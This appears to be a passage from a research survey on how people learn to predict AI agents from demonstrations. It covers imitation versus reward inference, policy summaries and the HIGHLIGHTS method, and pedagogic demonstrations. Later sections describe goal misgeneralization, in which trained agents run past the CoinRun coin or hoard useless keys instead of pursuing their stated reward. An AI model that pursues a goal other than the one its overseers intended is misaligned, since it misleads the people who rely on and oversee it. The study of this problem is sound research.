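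## Whether people really infer rewards from demonstrations

Even a teacher that adapts to one person's answers assumes that the person works out what the agent is trying to achieve and predicts its behaviour from that. But the person might simply remember what the agent did in a similar situation and expect it to do the same again. Researchers call this imitation learning, although the person only has to predict the agent's actions, not perform them.

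### Copying and inferring in the same scene

Suppose a viewer has seen the delivery robot take a detour of two extra steps around a patch of mud on one map, and walk through the mud on another map where the detour would have taken four. A third map looks almost identical to the first, but a wall makes the detour six steps long, and the robot walks through the mud. A viewer who infers rewards predicts this, because if avoiding a patch isn't worth four steps, it can't be worth six. A viewer who copies predicts a detour, because the robot took one on the most similar map.

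A viewer who infers rewards can use a few close decisions to predict the robot's behaviour on many other maps, but an imitator needs to have seen an example similar to every situation the robot will face. Copying would explain why people in Huang and colleagues' driving study did worst on a manoeuvre when they had seen only its opposite.

There is good evidence that people who learn by watching others both copy choices and infer goals. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2020), in *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*, had participants watch another agent choose between two of three slot machines. The machines paid out coloured tokens. Only one colour was worth money, and the agent knew which, but the participants didn't. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, describe a round in which the agent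 picks the left machine. This rules out red as the valuable colour but leaves blue and green. A participant who copies the agent will pick the left machine, while one who thinks the agent wants green tokens will pick the middle machine, which the agent did not choose.

A model that combined inferring goals with copying, and gave more weight to whichever had been more reliable, explained people's choices better than either strategy alone. People relied more on inferring goals when the agent's choices made its goal clear, and slightly more on copying when the valuable colour changed less often. If people watch robots in the same way, clear examples could encourage them to think about rewards rather than just copy. But these participants knew that the agent wanted one of three colours, and someone watching a robot may not know what the possible goals are.

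### A summary designed for an imitator

Lage and colleagues built a teacher for viewers who copy. Its learner model links all the states in a network, with stronger links between states that look more alike. For each action, a state that the viewer has seen scores 1 if the agent took that action there and 0 if it didn't. The score of an unseen state s is the weighted average of the scores of the others:

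score(s) = Σ v(s, s′) × score(s′) / Σ v(s, s′)

Here v(s, s′) is the similarity between s and another state s′. If the third mud map has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second, the detour scores 0.8 and the viewer expects the robot to take it. The result depends on how the viewer judges similarity. Someone who compared maps by the length of the detour would find the third map more similar to the second, and would predict the robot's route correctly without thinking about rewards.

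The teacher builds the summary one state at a time. At each step, it adds the state, with the agent's action there, that would leave the imitator with the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

Lage and colleagues compared these summaries with ones chosen by SCOT for a viewer who uses maximum-entropy IRL. They simulated both kinds of viewer in three tasks: an 81-cell grid with five kinds of tile, a small Pac-Man game, and an HIV treatment simulator in which the agent reads six measurements from a patient and decides whether to give each of two drugs. The imitator predicted the agent more accurately in the Pac-Man and HIV tasks, and the viewer who inferred rewards did so in the grid. With few exceptions, each viewer did much better with the summary designed for it.

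A mismatch isn't always so harmful. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) reports similar simulations, with larger summaries in the grid and Pac-Man. In Pac-Man and HIV treatment, some summaries still worked fairly well for a viewer who reasoned differently from the one assumed, but none did in the grid. A teacher that doesn't know how its viewers reason could look for such a summary, where one exists.

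### Two tasks, two ways of reasoning

Lage and colleagues recruited 147 participants through Mechanical Turk to find out which model fits people. Each participant saw one summary, for either the grid or the HIV simulator, and then predicted the agent's action in nine other states while the summary stayed on screen. The table compares their accuracy with that of the simulated viewers on the same nine states.

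| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward reasoner | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitators | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Reward reasoners | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Imitators | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Reward reasoners | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time in the HIV task and 20% in the grid. The researchers picked summaries and test states that clearly showed the effect of a mismatch, so the simulated differences may be larger than usual.

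In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the imitation summary (p < 0.001). When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% described some form of copying, such as looking for the most similar chart. Only one person mentioned what a treatment was meant to achieve.

However, the task made it hard to reason about rewards. To plan with a reward function, a viewer has to know what each action does, and the effects of two disguised drugs on six measurements are hard to work out. Lage and colleagues chose the task partly for this reason. The summaries also differed in form, with 12 separate states in the imitation summary and four trajectories of three states each in the other. Consecutive states tend to be alike, so the trajectories may have covered fewer situations.

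In the grid, 27% of participants described inferring rewards and 15% described copying. The remaining descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring rewards got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described copying (p < 0.001). This doesn't prove that reward reasoning led to better predictions, because people described their method after using it. Someone who has discovered that the agent heads for blue tiles can easily state a goal, while others may fall back on counting colours.

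The summary designed for reward reasoners didn't help even the 20 people who reasoned about rewards, which is more troubling for the Bayesian approach. Switching to that summary raised the simulated reward reasoner's accuracy from 22% to 100%. Twenty people are too few to reveal a modest benefit, but a benefit close to that large should have been obvious.

One reason may be that people considered the wrong features. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to tile colour. A viewer who infers rewards as the model assumes can still reach a conclusion that the teacher never considered.

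People may also look for a rule in an agent's moves, rather than inferring a goal or recalling a similar case. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to think aloud while they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in it. One participant described the agent as following a fixed pattern of moves down and to the right.

### How people explained their predictions

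Narayan's thesis found much more reward reasoning among people who learned the delivery and skateboard games. Its main purpose was to test two teaching techniques from schools: having learners explain their answers and having them correct someone else's mistakes.

Narayan recruited 39 people online and gave them all the same demonstrations. In the tests between demonstrations, the control group predicted the robot's route on a new map. A second group also explained each prediction in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the error, and then gave and explained the right route. Narayan based the wrong routes on common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' study, such as cutting through mud as though it carried a smaller penalty than two steps. Everyone took a final test straight away, and 30 returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later.

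The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Neither technique significantly affected the number of optimal routes or regret in either test, or people's ratings of their understanding and effort. Both groups that wrote explanations gave more optimal routes in the delayed test than in the first one, while the control group gave fewer. Narayan interprets this as better retention, but the differences between groups weren't significant (p = 0.59 for optimal routes and p = 0.23 for regret). Five of the 13 people who only explained their predictions didn't return, compared with two of the 14 in the control group, and those who returned may have been more motivated.

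With about 13 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation. Narayan estimates that a repeat would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. Even 40 would probably be too few to reliably detect differences much smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

The explanations are more informative. Two coders sorted 363 explanations written by 25 people by kind, and Narayan classified each person by the kind they gave most often.

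| Most frequent kind of explanation | People |
|---|---|
| Features, their costs and trade-offs | 15 |
| The task or its instructions | 4 |
| How confident or confused they felt | 3 |
| Copying earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

Of the 25 people in this group, 15 (60%) reasoned mainly about rewards, which is compatible with a true share of about 39% to 79%. Those 15 also predicted the robot's behavior better than most of the others, but the groups they outperformed had only two to four people each, and Narayan reports no statistical test of the difference.

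The coders agreed on 78% of the explanations that both of them read. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.63, which Narayan calls moderate agreement. It implies that the coders would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance. They evidently found some explanations hard to categorize.

The games may have led people to think about rewards, because their maps make the features conspicuous. As in Lee's 2021 study, abstract shapes represented the features, with yellow squares for mud and green hexagons for recharging stations. But a green hexagon on a plain grid can still make viewers wonder what it is worth, and one participant wrote about testing a theory of "green's value". Having to explain every prediction may also have encouraged people to think about rewards. The control group didn't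 write explanations, so there is no record of how its members reasoned.

Across the three tasks, reward reasoning was more common where the features were easier to pick out. Only one of 72 people reported it in the HIV task, compared with 27% in the grid task, where people knew that colour mattered, and 60% in Narayan's games. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that clearer features encourage reward reasoning. An experiment could test this by listing the features for one group but not another, and using maps like the third mud map, where copying and inferring lead to different predictions. Researchers could then judge how people reasoned from their predictions instead of their own descriptions.

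### Choosing important moments instead

A teacher can avoid the question of how viewers reason by choosing examples without a learner model. The best-known method of this kind comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's best and worst action values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS treats a state as important if a wrong action there would lose many points, so it favours different examples than the Bayesian methods do. Suppose the delivery robot can either cross a patch of mud, which loses 3 points, or go round it. The two routes differ by 1 point if the detour takes two steps, 3 points if it takes six, and 17 points if it takes twenty. HIGHLIGHTS would show the twenty-step case, from which the viewer would learn little about the penalty for mud, whereas a teacher that assumes an exact learner would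 show the two-step case.

In the experiments, the algorithm selected the five most important moments from 50 games of Pac-Man played by an agent. It showed each moment in a 40-step clip, so viewers could see what led up to it and what followed. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids near-duplicates. It compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the older moment only if the new one is more important.

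Amir and Amir trained three agents for different lengths of time and asked people which of two agents they would like to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. Someone who would be right 60% of the time after random clips would be right about 78% of the time after HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over clips from the start of the agent's play was much larger. Those clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS when people compared the two agents closest in skill.

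People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose more accurately between the medium and the best agent with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't tell what a short summary has left out.

These results show that selecting demonstrations can help people even without a model of how people learn. But choosing the better of two agents is a different task from predicting what one agent will do. A viewer who sees an agent escape from ghosts can judge that it is skilled without knowing how it weighs food against danger. The method also relies on the agent's action values, so it may miss important moments if the agent is poorly trained.

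### Written summaries

A teacher can also describe in words how an agent generally behaves, so that the viewer doesn't have to infer it. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into text and had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, summarise the patterns. Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning wrote their own summaries of the same agents. The generated summaries covered about 81% of these experts' points, and the experts endorsed about 82% of the generated points. Both figures give half credit for partial matches. One generated summary included the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls, which none of the three experts for that agent had observed.

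The researchers then compared these written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. They analysed the answers of 192 people, who learned about agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. Of these people, 75.5% preferred the written summary. But when they had to identify which of three videos showed the agent from a summary, neither format led to significantly more correct answers for any of the three agents. For one agent, people who read the text were more confident.

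The study doesn't show that text works as well as demonstrations chosen to reveal rewards, because it didn't include any such demonstrations. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picks important and varied moments, whatever they reveal about the reward function. Inferring rewards would also have helped little in telling the agents apart. Two of them had the same goal, to unlock the door in as few steps as possible, and differed in how far they could see. The third acted at random.

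The study does offer a reason not to judge demonstrations by how much people like them. It also suggests that text and demonstrations could be combined. Text could tell viewers which features matter, which the Bayesian methods assume they already know, and demonstrations could then show how the agent trades those features off. Admoni and colleagues propose pairing each written pattern with clips that illustrate it, which would also let viewers check the text for errors.

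### What viewers believe before the first demonstration

A viewer who does infer rewards still needs a prior. Teachers have usually assumed a uniform one, but real viewers probably start with one much closer to their own preferences.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, found this tendency in people predicting how an AI would classify photographs. For each image, they chose between two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole". The AI was wrong two-thirds of the time. One group received no explanation, while another saw example images picked by the Bayesian Teaching rule, along with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

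| Viewer | Correct predictions when the AI was right | Correct predictions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who knows the true label and expects the AI to give it | 100% | 0% |
| People with no explanation | 85% | 33% |
| People with examples and maps | 79% | 44% |

People mostly expected the AI to classify things as they did, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. When the AI was wrong, they predicted its answers less accurately than chance, and they did worse the more familiar the categories were. The explanations reduced belief projection, but people still predicted the AI's mistakes less accurately than chance.

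The examples contributed little to this improvement. Compared with random examples, well-chosen ones helped people recognise when the AI would be right, but had no significant effect when it would be wrong (p = 0.08). The saliency maps helped people anticipate mistakes. This is only indirect evidence about demonstrations, because the examples were training images and didn't show the AI making a surprising choice, such as a robot walking through mud when the viewer expected it to go round.

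People can project goals onto an agent as well as judgements. In Hilpert and colleagues' study, one participant who watched the agent on the frozen lake thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function contained nothing about safety.

A teacher that wrongly assumes a uniform prior can overestimate what its viewers have learned. Suppose a viewer who dislikes mud expects the delivery robot to avoid it too, and gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to mud penalties of 1, 3 and 5. The true penalty is 3. The robot takes a two-step detour and then declines a four-step one. Using the softmax likelihood with β = 1, the teacher calculates that the viewer gives the true penalty a probability of 0.51. The viewer actually gives it 0.34 and still thinks 5 is more likely. If the teacher had known the viewer's prior, it could have shown the robot declining two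 four-step detours, which would have raised the probability to 0.43.

A few extra demonstrations can correct this kind of mistake. This viewer would need six pairs of such maps to reach a probability of 0.95, while a viewer with a uniform prior would need five. Projection is more harmful when it makes the viewer overlook a feature, because more demonstrations can't correct that.

A uniform prior also makes assumptions. If all directions of the weight vector are equally likely and the viewer knows only that steps carry a penalty, there is a 50% chance that mud earns a reward. Few people would believe that about real mud, though they might about a yellow square. The prior was therefore more realistic in Lee's and Narayan's experiments than it would be for a passenger, who already has opinions about braking and overtaking.

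Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (in the workshop volume collected by Alon and colleagues) criticise earlier policy summaries for ignoring what the user already believes, and choose demonstrations based on those beliefs. A teacher could estimate a real person's beliefs by giving a quiz like Qian and colleagues' before showing any demonstrations.

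## Whether the demonstrations match what the agent does

A viewer who has the right prior and reasons well can still be wrong about an agent that behaves differently in the demonstrations than in use. Sometimes the teacher deliberately changes a trajectory to make the reward function easier to infer. The mismatch can also be accidental, when the teacher computes the best trajectories for the reward function that engineers wrote down but training has produced an agent that pursues something else.

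### Showing a task instead of doing it

Someone who handles raw chicken while cooking dinner washes their hands and carries on. If they were teaching a beginner, they might make sure that the beginner saw them do it, to signal that raw meat mustn't touch other food. Ho and colleagues use this example in *Showing versus Doing* to introduce their model of how people demonstrate. The model has three steps:

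1. Doing. An ordinary agent follows a softmax policy, which gives each trajectory ξ a probability P(ξ | R) under each reward function R.
2. Observing. A viewer who assumes that the agent is just doing the task starts from equal priors and uses Bayes' rule to find P(R | ξ).
3. Showing. The demonstrator chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to P(R | ξ)^α, where R is now the true reward function. A larger α means a stronger preference for the clearest trajectories.

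Suppose an agent starts in the lower left corner of a grid, and its goal is equally likely to be the upper right or lower right corner. If its goal is the upper corner, it is equally likely to go up or right first. If its goal is the lower corner, it always goes right first. A viewer who sees it go right gives the upper corner a probability of one third, while a viewer who sees it go up is certain that the goal is the upper corner. If the model considers only this first move, a demonstrator whose goal is the upper corner moves up first 75% of the time with α = 1, and 90% of the time with α = 2.

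The third step doesn't depend on how much reward the trajectory earns. The model limits waste only by excluding trajectories that are very long or that an ordinary agent would hardly ever take. When extra steps reduce the reward only slightly, it therefore predicts that demonstrators will sometimes go in loops to repeat a revealing move.

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other half, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner would do after watching them. The teachers took the more revealing approach in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others (p < 0.001), even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway. The teachers also swerved more often on the way to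 one goal, which the model did not predict.

The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour either was safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own route. Those in the teaching group also earned the points that a learner would win on another grid after watching them.

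| Measure | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first such visit | 82% | 87% |
| Squares revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were significant (p < 0.01). The t-value printed for revisited squares, 2.82, is about half of what the averages and standard errors imply, but the difference would be significant with either value. The two groups earned about the same reward (p = 0.80), so showing barely reduced the demonstrators' own reward in this task.

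Ho and colleagues then gave the trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that they come from someone doing a task. It recovered the true rewards better from the teaching group's trajectories than from the others, and the same was true of trajectories generated by the model. The paper reports results for no other learner, so the experiments show how people teach, but not how much human viewers learn from the demonstrations.

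In other tasks, a demonstrator has to give up some reward to teach well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example in which a robot watches a person make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, so two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that staples are much better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

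In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated navigation task, the robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL. Across 500 random reward functions, it had significantly less regret after instructive demonstrations than after optimal ones. In one example, the optimal demonstrator went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator visited both high-reward areas.

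### Planning a demonstration around the viewer's beliefs

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein apply this idea to policy summaries in the workshop volume collected by Alon and colleagues. Their method sets up a second planning problem with the same states, actions and transitions as the agent's own. Only the reward is different:

reward for action a in state s = P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, R)

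The numerator is the softmax probability of the action under the true reward function R*. The denominator is its average probability under reward functions sampled from the viewer's current belief, which the method estimates with ValueWalk. An action scores highly if it is much more probable under the true reward function than the viewer expects. After the viewer sees the action, Bayes' rule would multiply their probability for the true reward function by this ratio.

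The method can choose an action that the agent itself would not take. In the earlier example, the viewer thinks that the delivery robot loses 1, 3 or 5 points for crossing a patch of mud, with β = 1. The true penalty is 3, and the robot takes two extra steps to go round one patch rather than cross it.

| Viewer's belief | Ratio for going round | Ratio for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| All three costs equally likely | 1.12 | 0.77 |
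| After seeing the robot go round once | 0.94 | 1.20 |

The planner first has the robot go around the mud, as it really would. The viewer then overestimates how reliably the robot avoids mud, so if the planner had to use the same map again, it would send the robot through the mud. That would raise the viewer's probability for the true cost from 0.37 to 0.45, whereas a second detour would lower it. A method that chooses only the map could never show this crossing, because the robot itself never crosses the mud.

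The planner also adds up the ratios along a trajectory, although their combined effect on the viewer's belief is their product. Ignoring discounting, it would choose ratios of 0.5 and 2 over two ratios of 1.2, because they add up to 2.5 rather than 2.4. But the first pair leaves the viewer's probability for the true reward function unchanged, while the second raises it by 44%. Using the logarithm of the ratio as the reward would correct this, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

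Choudhury and colleagues tried the method on a toy gridworld with three goals of different value. They report that it reduced policy loss and that the simulated viewer's posterior came closer to the true rewards, but they give no numbers. They leave human studies and comparisons with existing machine-teaching methods to future work.

### Taking an exaggerated trajectory for normal behaviour

The harm done by an exaggerated demonstration depends on how the viewer reasons. When the robot crosses the mud to correct a softmax viewer's belief, the viewer treats the crossing as something the robot does occasionally and ends up closer to the truth. An exact learner seeing the same crossing concludes that the penalty for mud is at most 2 and permanently rules out the true penalty. A viewer who copies the robot expects it to cross mud on similar maps, where it will actually go around.

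Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the same kind of mismatch when a robot learns from a person. The person may be showing or just doing the task, and the robot may assume either. Milli and Dragan prove that the robot is safer assuming the person is just doing the task. With that assumption, it learns at least as much from someone who is showing as from someone who is just doing the task. If the robot instead assumes showing when the person is just doing the task, it learns no more than it would have with the right assumption, and possibly less.

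Milli and Dragan tested this on the trajectories from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. The robot did significantly worse when it mistook people doing the task for people teaching it than when it made the opposite mistake. Surprisingly, it did slightly better by assuming people were just doing the task even when they were teaching, although that difference wasn't significant. They found evidence that this is partly because people vary in how much they adapt their behaviour to teach.

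The proof applies to any two parties with the same payoff, so it should also apply to a robot demonstrating to a person, provided the person reasons as modeled. In the grid with two corners, suppose the robot is heading for the upper one, isn't trying to teach, and happens to start by going right. A viewer who knows the robot is just doing the task gives the wrong corner a probability of 67%, while a viewer who thinks it is teaching, with α = 1, gives that corner 80%, because a teacher would probably have gone up. A teacher that chooses only the map should therefore tell viewers that the robot is behaving normally.

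The proof is less reassuring about exaggerated demonstrations. Milli and Dragan's tests measured how accurately the learner identified the reward function, but a passenger or someone working alongside the robot needs to predict its behaviour. Someone could learn from a looping trajectory exactly which tiles are safe and still expect the robot to go in loops at work. Loops would also mislead viewers about the delivery robot's rewards. The robot loses a point for each extra step, but a viewer who assumes the loops are normal behaviour has reason to think the penalty is smaller. A teacher could reduce both risks by labelling exaggerated clips and following each with the robot's ordinary route on the same map.

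### When the agent doesn't follow its stated reward

In Huang and colleagues' driving scenes and Lee and colleagues' grid games, the demonstrations were optimal trajectories for a known reward function. These trajectories match the agent's behavior if the agent plans with that function, but a trained agent may have learned something else.

Suppose engineers penalise the delivery robot 3 points per patch of mud, but after training it behaves as though the penalty were 5. A teacher that plans trajectories from the stated reward shows the robot taking the usual two-step detour and declining the four-step one. From these, an exact learner correctly places the stated penalty between 2 and 4, but wrongly predicts that the real robot will cross mud to save four steps. Recordings of the real robot would show it taking both detours and declining a six-step one, so the learner would place the penalty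 the robot acts on between 4 and 6.

The difference can be in the goal itself, not just in a weight. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that remained competent in new situations but pursued the wrong goal. One of them played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

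The training levels couldn't have revealed this, because an agent that seeks the coin and one that just runs right behave identically there. A viewer who thought the two goals equally likely would still think so after a thousand clips from those levels. Testing a third possibility, that the agent seeks the wall, requires yet another kind of level.

| Level | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that runs right | Agent that seeks the wall |
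|---|---|---|---|
| Coin next to the end wall | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |
| Coin on a ledge halfway along | Climbs to the coin | Runs past it | Runs past it |
| The same, with an end wall that the agent can pass through | Climbs to the coin | Goes through the wall | Stops at the wall |

Researchers have to choose the coin's position carefully, because an agent that ignores the coin often picks it up by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin would get it 95% of the time, and one that runs right would get it 55% of the time. A viewer with equal priors who sees the agent collect the coin becomes only 63% sure that the agent was seeking it. If the agent runs past the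 coin, the viewer becomes 90% sure that it wasn't. The most useful levels are therefore those in which an agent that runs right would miss the coin.

To separate the last two goals, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had learned to run right. However, the agent's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. A teacher that relied on these estimates to identify the agent's goal would describe the agent as seeking the wall, which is neither the stated goal nor the one the agent acts on.

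Another agent had to collect keys and open chests, and earned rewards only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A planner that used the stated reward would ignore the extra keys, so its trajectories would not show the behaviour a user most needs to know about.

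More varied training can prevent some of these failures. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A teacher still has to check the finished agent, because the stated reward is the same whether or not training succeeded.

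### Modelling beliefs about policies instead of rewards

One solution is for the teacher to track what the viewer believes about the agent's policy, without assuming that the policy is optimal for any reward function. Qian and colleagues' Personalized Policy Summarization takes this approach and draws its demonstrations from the agent's real policy, which may result from planning, reinforcement learning or hand-written rules.

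The method's list of candidate policies has to include the real one, which raises the same problem as a list of reward functions. Someone who has never imagined that an agent might run past the coin can't give that policy a high probability, whatever the list contains. The teacher still has to choose the right levels, because the policies "seek the coin" and "run right" match on every level where the coin is at the end.

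Policies also carry over to new situations less easily than rewards, because a list of actions for each state covers only the states on the list. Qian and colleagues partly avoided this problem by building their candidate policies from goals, such as every combination of doors the robot might be trying to reach. This makes the policies easier to understand, but it brings back the assumption that some simple goal explains the agent's behavior.

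### Inferring a reward function from the trained agent

The teacher could instead run IRL on the agent first, then use the inferred reward function as its target. For the delivery robot, this would replace the stated penalty of 3 with a value between 4 and 6. The demonstrations should still be recordings of the agent, since trajectories planned from the inferred weights would repeat any mistake in those weights.

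Like any use of IRL, this leaves some ambiguity about the reward. As Langosco and colleagues note, goal misgeneralisation can arise from untested trade-offs like those Amin and Singh described in IRL. Recordings from the training levels would fit a reward for reaching the coin, reaching the wall or running right equally well. But a teacher with a simulator can move the coin and see what the agent does, which an observer with only old recordings can't do.

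The agent's behaviour may also fit no reward function well. Langosco and colleagues test for this in a small gridworld by comparing two explanations of a trajectory. One averages over agents that pursue different goals, and the other over fixed policies that pursue no particular goal. With equal priors, the probability of being goal-directed was over 0.999 for an agent that navigated to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere. IRL suits the first agent, which has a goal, although not the intended one, but would attribute to the second a goal it doesn't have.

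This check would be hard to apply to a large agent. The researchers could list every square of the gridworld as a possible goal, but Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

### Sampling situations from the real controller

A teacher can also search for situations in which the real agent behaves in a particular way, without explaining that behaviour through a reward function. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, developed this approach for image classifiers. The user specifies a level of confidence, such as 50% for each of two labels, and the method looks for realistic images that produce it:

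P(image | target confidence) ∝ P(image) × P(target confidence | image)

The first factor favours images that are likely to occur, and the second favours images that bring the classifier's output close to the target. An exact match would be almost impossible to find, so the method tolerates small differences and uses MCMC to move towards suitable images. For example, it found a scene of cubes and cylinders that a classifier labelled as containing a sphere with 97.1% confidence. When the researchers removed one small red cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%.

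Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, extended the approach to robots. The user chooses a measurable behaviour, such as how far the robot strays from a straight line, and a target value for it. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with a random situation, such as an arrangement of obstacles, and run the robot's controller in it.
2. Measure the behaviour, and score the situation by how likely it is to occur and how close the behaviour is to the target.
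3. Change the situation slightly, run the controller again and compute the new score.
4. Compare the two scores to decide whether to move to the new situation, as PolicyWalk does with reward functions, and correct for changes that are easier to propose than to reverse.
5. Repeat, and use the situations visited as the sample.

The trajectories always come from the controller itself. Weighting situations by likelihood also corrects the Bayesian teachers' tendency to pick close decisions, however rarely they come up. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves violently if it meets a farm animal at 60 miles an hour. If the car will drive only in New York City, it is more useful to know that it swerves a little when a pedestrian steps towards it.

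One of the controllers had learned to cross a space full of obstacles by imitating a planner. When Zhou and colleagues sampled situations in which it stayed close to a straight line, it mostly passed the obstacles on the left and kept very near them. They attribute the leftward bias to chance in the data or training, and the narrow margins to the example paths, which passed close to obstacles. A reward function for short, safe paths wouldn't favor the left, so trajectories planned with it wouldn't have revealed the bias.

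The sampling also helped the researchers improve a controller for a simulated arm that often failed to reach its target. Its most successful attempts were all on the left side of a table, because the arm's body tended to hit a divider when it reached to the right. The researchers made the arm keep further away from the divider, and it then succeeded on both sides. The method also found situations in which an arm controller trained by reinforcement learning moved the hand much less than usual (0.69, compared with an average of 0.96).

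RoCUS has no model of the viewer, and users have to know which behaviour to look for. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate RoCUS through their own analyses of the controllers, so it isn't clear from their results how much the samples would help someone else predict a robot. A Bayesian teacher could add a model of the viewer and score each situation by how much seeing the controller's real trajectory would improve the viewer's predictions.

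These experiments give little indication of how well any of the remedies would work for a large learned agent. The learned controllers in RoCUS steered a point around obstacles and moved a simulated arm with seven joints, and Qian and colleagues' larger task had 1,600 states. A teacher that samples from the real controller can do so even when the policy is too complicated to list or explain, but it has to run the controller again for each new situation, and the sampling takes thousands of runs.

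The result also depends on which situations the method treats as possible. If it searches only CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, it will never find the agent running past a coin. Booth and colleagues warn that a system may have defects even if a search finds no bad examples, and that users who see none may trust the system too much.
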